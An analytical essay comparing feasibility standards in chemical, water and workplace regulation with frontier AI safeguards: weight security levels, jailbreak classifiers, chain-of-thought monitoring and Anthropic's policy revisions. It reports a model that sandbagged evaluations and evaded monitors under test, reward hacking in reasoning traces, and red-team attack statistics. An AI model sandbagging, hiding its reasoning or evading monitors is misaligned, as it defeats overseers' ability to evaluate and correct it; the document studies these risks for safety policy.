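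OSHA now requires less of employers than the lead ruling allows. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, the agency considers a limit technologically feasible if employers can meet it in most operations most of the time, using controls that are well known and already in some use. It presumes that an industry can afford costs below 1 per cent of its revenue and 10 per cent of its profits. Its evidence comes from site visits, surveys and expert opinion based on existing practice. OSHA has to convince a court with this evidence, so its limits tend to follow what firms commonly do already. If no firm has tried a better control, inspectors have nothing to observe, and the industry's lack of effort helps it get a looser limit.

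This can leave workers with a large risk. In 2006 OSHA cut the limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that welders inhale, from 52 micrograms to 5. It had proposed 1 but decided that too many employers could meet that limit only with respirators, which the agency does not count when judging feasibility. At 5 micrograms OSHA still expected 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career, a risk it called "clearly significant" and at least ten times the one in Stevens's petrol example.

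### Separate numbers for drinking water

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA normally sets two levels for a contaminant. The first is a health goal, the level at which EPA expects no harm, with a margin of safety. Nobody has to meet the goal, so EPA can set it without considering feasibility, and for most carcinogens it is zero. The second is an enforceable limit, which EPA must set as close to the goal as is feasible.

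EPA judges feasibility by the best treatment that works in the field as well as in the laboratory, and by what large water systems can afford. Since 1996 it has also been allowed to set a looser limit than the feasible one if the benefits of the feasible limit would not justify its costs. It used this power for arsenic, which occurs naturally in groundwater and causes cancer. The old limit was 50 micrograms per litre. EPA set the goal at zero and found that 3 micrograms was feasible, but in January 2001 it chose a limit of 10 after estimating the yearly costs and benefits of four options.

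| Limit, in micrograms per litre | Cost, in millions of dollars a year | Benefits EPA could value, in millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 698–792 | 214–491 |
| 5 | 415–472 | 191–356 |
| 10 | 180–206 | 140–198 |
| 20 | 67–77 | 66–75 |

The decision was controversial, but anyone could see how far the limit was from the goal, and how much of the gap was due to technology and how much to cost. EPA had never told the public this about vinyl chloride. A new administration delayed the arsenic rule for review, then kept the limit at 10 after a National Academies panel found that the cancer risk was higher than EPA had estimated. Water systems had until January 2006 to comply, and the smallest could apply for exemptions lasting up to nine more years.

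Water systems are less able than car makers to hide what is possible. They usually serve separate areas and do not compete, and they buy treatment equipment from suppliers that profit by showing it works. They also have to test their water and report the results to customers. Where measuring a contaminant is not feasible, EPA can prescribe a treatment method instead. In 1989, for example, it required systems that draw on rivers and lakes to remove or kill 99.9 per cent of *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite. Operators show that they comply by running approved filters and disinfection correctly, and do not have to count the parasites in the treated water.

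### Clean air after 1990

When Congress replaced section 112 in 1990, it listed 189 pollutants in the law, so that officials could no longer avoid regulating a substance by declining to list it. It also let EPA set limits without first deciding what was safe. In an industry with at least thirty plants, the limit for existing plants can be no looser than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent of those for which EPA has data. In a smaller industry, EPA uses the average of the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant already operating.

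Suppose an industry has fifty plants, and the cleanest six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 kilograms of a pollutant for each tonne of product. The floor is their average, 4 kilograms. It stays at 4 even if the typical plant emits 20 and its owner insists that no plant could get below 15. EPA cannot use cost as a reason to relax the floor, and considers cost only when deciding whether to require something stricter.

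Under this design, a lagging firm gains nothing by understating its abilities, because EPA relies on measurements from its cleaner rivals. Firms with the cleanest plants may welcome the rule, since most of the expense falls on their competitors, whereas Ford in 1973 risked losing out by moving first. The weakness is that the floor is an average of what the best plants already achieve, so it will be lax if every plant controls a pollutant badly.

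Congress therefore required EPA to assess the remaining risk within eight years of setting a technology-based standard, and to tighten the standard if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. EPA follows two steps that the D.C. Circuit set out in the vinyl chloride case. It first decides what risk is acceptable, usually a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. It then tries to limit the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible. EPA must also check every eight years whether technology has improved. It missed many of these deadlines, and environmental groups had to sue to get the reviews done.

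The law also lets the president exempt a plant for two years at a time after finding that the necessary technology is unavailable and that an exemption serves national security. In 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of coal-fired power plants from a tighter rule on mercury and other toxic metals, declaring that no commercially viable technology existed to meet it. EPA had concluded the year before that such technology did exist. Because the standard is calculated from the best performers, it does not depend on a firm's own claims about feasibility, but a president can accept those claims without doing the calculation.

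### What is reasonably practicable in Britain

British law requires the firm to make the first judgment about what is feasible. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually express as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

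Suppose a new guard would cut each worker's yearly risk of death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over twenty years in a factory with fifty workers, it would prevent an expected 0.4 deaths. If each death prevented is worth £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. A guard costing £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but British law would probably still require it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If courts regarded three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the firm would have to spend up to £2.4 million. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator, has not fixed a multiple, but expects it to rise with the risk.

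HSE also sets an upper limit on risk that applies even when meeting it is not feasible. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers in all but exceptional circumstances. For members of the public exposed to somebody else's hazard, the limit is 1 in 10,000, the same as the nuclear regulators use. A firm that cannot get below the limit should stop the activity. The duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable applies mainly between that limit and about 1 in a million, below which HSE does not usually press for further reductions.

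OSHA's chromium limit looks lax by this standard. The upper end of OSHA's risk estimate is 45 deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years, an average of 1 in 1,000 a year, which equals the British ceiling. The American statute has no such ceiling, so OSHA would have had to accept an even higher risk if industry could not have achieved a lower one.

HSE proposes a separate limit for large accidents. It would regard an accident that kills fifty or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The hypothetical rule on weight security allowed a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, so it would only just meet that limit even if the catastrophe killed no more than fifty people.

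A British firm has several reasons not to exaggerate its difficulties. If HSE prosecutes, the firm must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. HSE treats established good practice in the industry as a minimum and does not accept that a firm is too poor to follow it. In high-hazard industries such as offshore oil, the regulator must also accept an operator's safety case before the operator may start work. Even so, most of the evidence is the firm's own estimate of how likely an accident is, and an inspector may find it hard to show that a complex calculation is too optimistic.

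### Whether feasibility is a sensible test

In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) argue that American regulators should abandon feasibility analysis, which Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, describes as reducing a risk as far as possible without ending the activity that causes it. This approach does not require regulators to compare the harm prevented with the cost. A rich industry may therefore have to spend enormous sums to prevent a small harm, while an industry close to bankruptcy can go on causing a great one. Masur and Posner conclude that feasibility analysis produces both too much regulation and too little, and that no moral theory justifies it.

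They also make practical complaints, drawn from an OSHA rule on chromium and an EPA rule on paper mills. An agency can change the result by defining an industry more broadly or narrowly, and it tends to consider only existing technology. A rule that firms could afford today may be unaffordable after other rules have used up their profits, so the order in which an agency issues rules can determine how strict each one is.

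Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, defends what he calls the feasibility principle, under which agencies should reduce serious hazards as far as they can without causing widespread plant closures. He imagines a rule that costs $10 million and prevents one painful death from cancer. If television makers pass on the cost by adding $10 to the price of each of a million sets, nobody suffers much and the agency should act. If the same $10 million shuts down much of an industry and puts 10,000 people out of work, the choice is hard. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the two cases alike. Driesen thinks the difference matters because losing a job, like falling ill, does serious harm to a particular person.

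He also argues that cost-benefit analysis has the same practical faults. A court that reviewed EPA's ban on asbestos put the cost per life saved at $2 million to $4 million across all products, but at $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe alone. For chromium, the yearly cost of a 1-microgram limit was $552 million to $570 million, and its benefits were between $53 million and $1.38 billion. Of the six limits OSHA considered, five had costs within the range of possible benefits, so OSHA could not choose a limit by comparing the two. It could choose one through feasibility analysis, because it found that anything stricter than 5 micrograms would destroy at least one industry.

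Driesen's reply is convincing on practicality, but a principle that gives clear answers can still give bad ones. He accepts that his may leave very harmful substances under-regulated, though he says Congress can make stricter rules for those, and he endorses the principle only with reservations. He also notes that many kinds of pollution build up from many sources, so regulators who are lenient with one struggling industry can often compensate by being stricter with others.

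That defence does not carry over well to the theft of a dangerous AI model. If a hostile state steals one developer's weights, stronger security at another developer does not repair the damage. Driesen's comparison also depends on unregulated hazards and closures causing roughly similar amounts of harm, which is doubtful if the hazard is a catastrophe and the closures affect a few well-funded companies. Masur and Posner's alternative would be no easier to apply, since estimates of catastrophic AI risk are likely to be even less certain than the chromium estimates, which had a 26-fold range.

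### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The best-performer floor needs enough firms to compare. METR counted twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, so the best 12 per cent would be one or two companies. The Clean Air Act's rule for small industries would use the best five, nearly half of them. Even fewer companies have had to apply the safeguards for a high capability threshold. In a group this small, a leading developer that chose not to improve its security would noticeably lower the floor, including for itself. Regulators could compare developers with banks or defence contractors, but those organisations do not have to protect one very valuable file while running it for millions of customers.

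All the American designs also depend heavily on measurement. Under OSHA's lead standard, an employer whose air exceeds the limit must test every quarter until two consecutive results, at least a week apart, fall below it. Testers can measure some AI safeguards similarly, by counting how often attackers get a dangerous answer past a filter, although attackers will keep changing their methods. The drinking water approach of prescribing a treatment and the British safety case fit undetectable thefts of model weights better. But EPA tested filters against real parasites before relying on them, and offshore operators have decades of records about failed valves and pumps. AI developers have far less experience to support a similar argument.

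These laws also work on slower schedules than AI development may allow. Smelters had ten years to rebuild, and EPA has eight years before it must review the remaining risk from a factory, while Anthropic's leadership thought it might have two years or less. By the time of a review on EPA's schedule, developers would have replaced the model several times. Delay is also less tolerable for AI than it was for lead, because a developer cannot recover stolen weights. While smelters rebuilt, respirators and medical checks protected workers, and a worker whose blood-lead level rose could be moved to another job.

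The economic part of the lead ruling applies much better to frontier AI. The judges asked whether the industry would survive and whether competing firms faced the same deadline. They did not consider a limit infeasible just because one firm would lose its position, so a developer's claim that it would fall behind its rivals would not be enough. Limits on frontier AI could often pass this test if a regulator bound all developers, at least for safeguards that somebody knows how to build. Foreign competitors outside the regulator's reach would complicate this, as they do for smelters.

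A regulator can publish a health goal separately from an enforceable limit without meeting any of these conditions. EPA did not need to know how to remove all arsenic from water before setting a goal of zero. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly separates what the company recommends to the industry from what it promises to do alone. By law, EPA must set its limit as close to the goal as is feasible, unless it can show that the extra cost is not justified, whereas Anthropic decides for itself how close its promises come to its recommendations.

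## Which frontier AI safeguards are out of reach

When OSHA needed to know whether smelters could meet a limit on lead, it could look at what the best smelters had already installed. The same approach gives mixed results for frontier AI. Developers already run filters against chemical and biological misuse that stop most attackers with little overhead. They have designs for facilities that would protect model weights from a leading state, but haven't built them. They are becoming less able to follow what their models are doing, and nobody knows how to prove that the risk of catastrophe is low.

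### Protecting model weights from a state

Nevo and colleagues based their five security levels on published sources and interviews with 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. Each level specifies which attackers a system should be able to stop and the minimum measures for stopping them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
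|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
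| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, eight layers |

A leading state may know of many software flaws that defenders will not discover for years. Defenders therefore need more security layers, because they have to assume that some will fail.

The hardware limit on outgoing data shows why the upper levels are hard to combine with a commercial service. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Suppose the machines holding a 2-terabyte model can send out only 10 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled them would need more than six years to extract the model, but the company could send customers fewer than 2,000 words a second in total. Sending 100,000 customers fifty words a second each would require about 30 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could extract the whole model in under a day. Some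 of the experts called such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND thought that no company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies would first have to develop several of the SL5 measures. The team left out measures that needed novel research, so the remaining work was mostly engineering, but they thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

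*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written later by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes that American intelligence agencies attack AI companies' systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot replicate. Nevo also wants the government to share technology that protects hardware from tampering, including some it has kept to itself, and to consider changing employment law so that companies can screen staff more thoroughly. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support.

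*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan so far. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, published this first draft in March. The group plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its design keeps model weights in sealed enclaves within a network that has no outside connections. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if every other defence fails, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

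The draft also identifies several gaps:

- Current AI chips do not fully protect a model from the computer that hosts them, and manufacturers do not design them to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop.
- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government involvement.
- Nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has altered to corrupt a model in training.
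- Engineers may be unable to secure long-distance links against a state, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

Detecting corrupted data is a research problem that more money may not solve. Closing the other gaps depends more on time, on what companies will give up and on what governments will provide. Nevo, the draft's lead author, estimated in a talk called *Security* that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Companies could therefore make large improvements with existing methods. Nevo thinks they haven't because of competition and because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

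Even SL5 would leave some valuable secrets exposed. A company can keep its model weights in one place, but the techniques used to build a model are spread across code, documents and employees' memories. RAND considers these techniques far harder to contain.

### Stopping chemical and biological misuse

A developer whose model could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon needs to stop users from getting that help. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but people find ways of prompting, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so it could help someone through every stage of making a weapon.

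Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version refused only 0.38 per cent more requests than an unguarded model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation increased computation by 23.7 per cent and acknowledges that a participant in a public contest found one universal jailbreak.

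*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a design that needs less computation. A simple detector, called a probe, estimates whether a conversation is harmful from the numbers that the protected model computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses these numbers. If its score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about one conversation in eighteen to the larger classifier.

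The researchers paid people to attack this design and three others by trying to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older system | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
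|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, down from about 24 per cent for the older one. It refuses one request in 2,000. Biologists may run into refusals more often than other users, because in a separate comparison the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the larger classifiers did.

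The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on security. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. But even if the newest system were no better than the older one, attackers would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one attack or none in that many attempts. This estimate assumes independent attempts and equally skilled attackers. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between some tests, which makes the systems harder to compare.

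Experts can also find jailbreaks that paid contests miss. Contestants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools. It is therefore encouraging that contestants found none for the newest system, but this is weak evidence that none exists.

Still, for the narrow set of topics that Anthropic's classifiers cover, serious attacks now seem to take skilled people tens of hours or more. These results count against a common pessimistic claim. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release, and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI,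 published the critique as its authors' own view.

OpenAI's more recent *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no success rates for attackers, so readers cannot use it to compare Astra with Anthropic's system.

Whether developers can meet a standard for misuse depends on how strict it is. They can probably already stop most novices, or come close. Nobody knows how to meet a standard that requires that no expert ever find a universal jailbreak, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust. Classifiers give no protection once someone steals the weights, so this safeguard depends partly on the previous one.

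### Following what a model is doing

A developer worried that a model might sabotage its work or deceive its users needs monitorability, a reliable way to tell from the model's outputs and reasoning what the model is doing and why. In the main method, a second AI system reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, and flags signs of such behavior.

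*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer design, which passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. A long chain of reasoning needs more steps than those layers allow, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People can usually understand these results because models learn from human writing. In earlier experiments, models that exploited flaws in a test sometimes wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

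Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Further training that rewards only correct answers could make that reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could teach it to leave things out. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

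Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of control over its chain of thought, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. The Stack, a technology publication, quotes OpenAI's more detailed system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

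OpenAI gave several reasons to be less concerned. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came from tests in which people had told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thought evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

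This last result is hard to interpret because the number of flags would fall if the model behaved better, but also if its reasoning revealed less and the reviewers relied on that reasoning. As monitoring gets weaker, a low count of detected problems becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably be unable to do what developers now rely on it to do.

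The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before writing anything. This resembles the designs that Korbak and colleagues warned about. Several of the safety experts who raised concerns feared that rivals would copy the technique and take it further, but they did not claim that the loops had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

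Developers have some control over how monitorable their models are. If monitorability falls during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest that a company consider using an earlier version of the model, or decide against a design that hides too much of its reasoning. The obstacle is partly competition, because a company that did this might give up performance its rivals kept. It may also be partly technical, because models that get better at reasoning internally need to write less down, and no one has shown how to prevent this without giving up some of the improvement. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, at "significant compute cost", but this extra monitoring is less useful if the model's written reasoning leaves more out.

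A regulator would also struggle to write the requirement. Korbak and colleagues said it was unclear how much monitorability would be enough to ensure safety in a given field. They warned against preserving the chain of thought in its present form regardless of the tradeoffs, because some kinds of training on a model's reasoning might make the model safer even if they made the reasoning slightly harder to read.

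### Proving that the risk is low

The most demanding requirement is for a developer to show that the chance of catastrophe is below an agreed limit. To check whether companies had tried, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks: Anthropic's from March 2025, Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's from February 2025, and a 2023 OpenAI version that has since been replaced. None gave a numerical level of risk that the company would accept after applying its safeguards or described a process for estimating probabilities.

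Collman and colleagues argue that a company should estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, fails to detect one, or fails to contain one. Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of anticipating the danger, a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, and a 95 per cent chance of containing it. The chance that it fails at one or more of these steps is 23 per cent. If one failure in a hundred leads to catastrophe, the overall risk is about 1 in 430. To reduce that to 1 in 5,000, HSE's suggested limit for large accidents, the company would have to succeed at each step more than 99 per cent of the time.

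Those numbers are invented, and developers cannot get better ones from experience. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in 5,000, someone would need to observe about 15,000 years without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and calculating how their failures combine. That works less well for an AI model, because its behaviour does not divide neatly into parts and its developer may replace it within a year.

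A more basic limitation of capability tests is that they only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails a task, a later user might still get it to succeed with better tools or further training. Collman and colleagues accuse companies of treating such results as an upper bound. Astra's ability to underperform undetected strengthens their point, because a developer cannot be sure that a low score reflects what the model can do.

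Companies might object that any estimate would be little more than a guess. Collman and colleagues reply that a wide range of uncertainty is an honest result, and that NASA and other organisations in mature industries publish estimates of catastrophic failure. An explicit guess also lets outsiders challenge the assumptions behind it. But a published figure can make a poor estimate look more reliable than it is, and companies would choose the assumptions. Collman and colleagues think an honest estimate would probably show that continued development is reckless, and believe companies avoid making one for that reason. Readers can reject that prediction and still accept that the frameworks omit a step that other dangerous industries attempt.

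*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) helps explain why those industries' methods do not transfer easily. Safety engineers normally begin by defining what a product is for and how people will use it. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and its abilities change with the prompts and tools people give it. The review finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that researchers lack a stable scientific consensus.

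Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts have yet to agree from those where experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations have not done it. They also note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company could start such a list now, and being unable to calculate the total risk does not excuse it from doing the work that is already possible.

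Developers sometimes cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biology found that member companies had converged on roughly the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. But they had not agreed on what "significantly" means. They also used different baselines. OpenAI measured help against the tools of 2021, Anthropic against online resources from 2023 and Amazon against whatever was currently available. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies agreed on what it can do.

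Developers also cannot test the outcome directly, since that would mean helping a novice make a weapon. They rely on substitutes such as exams, laboratory tasks and trials that compare people with and without a model's help. Advice alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker also needs equipment and materials. The Frontier Model Forum concluded that a single test was unlikely to settle the question and that it was still unclear what combination of evidence would. That helps explain why Anthropic was unsure for so long whether its model needed stronger biological safeguards.

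Cyber capabilities are easier to test, because a model can attack a copy of a real system without hurting anyone. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Even in cybersecurity, testers can more easily show that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't.

### Which could come first

Developers are closest to stopping misuse by novices. Anthropic's system already runs cheaply at scale. The remaining work, mostly independent testing and adoption by other companies, could take months.

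SL5 protection for weights probably comes next. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 is a goal set by people who want it to happen, and meeting it depends on chip makers, governments and companies starting long before they need the result. SL4 could come sooner. Monitorability is third because it is falling and nobody has defined the level developers need to reach. Proof that the overall risk is low comes last because it depends on knowing how well every other safeguard works, including against thefts and deception that leave no trace.

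The first and last places seem fairly certain, as long as the misuse standard concerns novices. If it also covers experts, misuse might fall behind weight security. The order of the middle two is close to a guess. Developers need years to build secure facilities, but they could recover some monitorability with their next model if they all agreed to avoid designs that hide reasoning. Without such an agreement, they might lose monitorability permanently.

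AI progress could also change the order. Better models may help companies find flaws in their own software, but Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve them first.

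## How Anthropic revised requirements it did not expect to meet

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic put strong filters against biological misuse on its models because the policy required them. The policy would later have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from states, but the company rewrote it before that requirement took effect. Karnofsky, who led the largest revision, argues that requirements the company could not meet had begun to damage its safety work. Critics say Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on.

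### A promise to stop, with an exception

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher numbers for more dangerous models. These are separate from RAND's five security levels. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away. It suspected that it could not supply some of the higher safeguards on its own, such as strong protection against misuse by states. It hoped that by the time those models arrived, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

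Karnofsky had similar doubts when he helped METR design such policies. He thought companies could not achieve security against state attackers if very powerful AI arrived soon, but that they could still agree it was desirable, start work and "figure something out" later. So Anthropic knew from the start that it might not be able to meet the upper requirements.

Readers could easily miss the policy's exception for what rivals do, because the opening sentence doesn't mention it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

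METR's 2023 proposal, however, suggested an exception that would let a developer keep going if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy always contained language like this, warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that many people nonetheless took the policy as a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

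### Eight revisions

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with numbered safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Looser rules for testing, less specific ASL-3 safeguards, a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and two AI research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
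| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry and drops the implied duty to pause alone |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's oversight trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The AI research threshold revised again, and new rules on redacting reports |

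In 2024, Anthropic made its first, small revisions to loosen requirements it had found hard to meet. The original policy called for a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic admitted finishing one round three days late. It had also promised tests that would give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase in scale away. It had not designed its tests in one field to do this, and it said that no current method could predict such a margin with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic thought these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

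The 2024 rewrite also narrowed the policy's scope. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2023 version used the term "containment", which was meant to cover both theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the company's computers. The new version covered only security. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, calling the commitment an unnecessary complication.

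Anthropic's next change loosened the ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month, it activated ASL-3 for the first time and declared that it met the loosened standard.

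Anthropic justified the amendment by pointing to the kind of harm that ASL-3 is meant to prevent. The main danger was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons, and they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding those employees from the requirement made little difference to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, the company worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

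This argument about which attack is likelier is reasonable, but a single employee who leaked the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards at once. The third of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop disloyal employees, among other attackers. Karnofsky later gave a different account of the problem. Some people at Anthropic had believed that ASL-3 security meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower target in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without needing some of the controls it built. The amendment adopted the lower target. Anthropic may sincerely have believed that insiders added little risk, but its published explanation did not mention that stopping them was also impractical.

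### Karnofsky's case for achievable targets

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks ASL-3 partly succeeded at the first aim and the higher levels failed at it.

The policy succeeded in making the models more resistant to jailbreaks. A company that wants to block dangerous answers needs help from many teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers must build classifiers into the products and keep running costs low. Someone must decide which customers should be exempt, and partner companies that offer the models on their own platforms must run the same filters. Many of the people involved are busy, and some doubt that the danger is real. The work got done because the policy had made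 robustness a declared company goal, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. He is much less sure that this goal deserved so much effort.

He says the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire, build capacity, and limit how fast data could leave its systems. But he worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from the many small, dull improvements that protect a company against every sort of attack.

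Work on ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had driven ASL-3, and its goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps also making models resist jailbreaks by those attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without something close to a pause. Staff could try long-shot projects that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

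The requirements also affected how staff judged their models. If they found a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky thought could badly damage the company for little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

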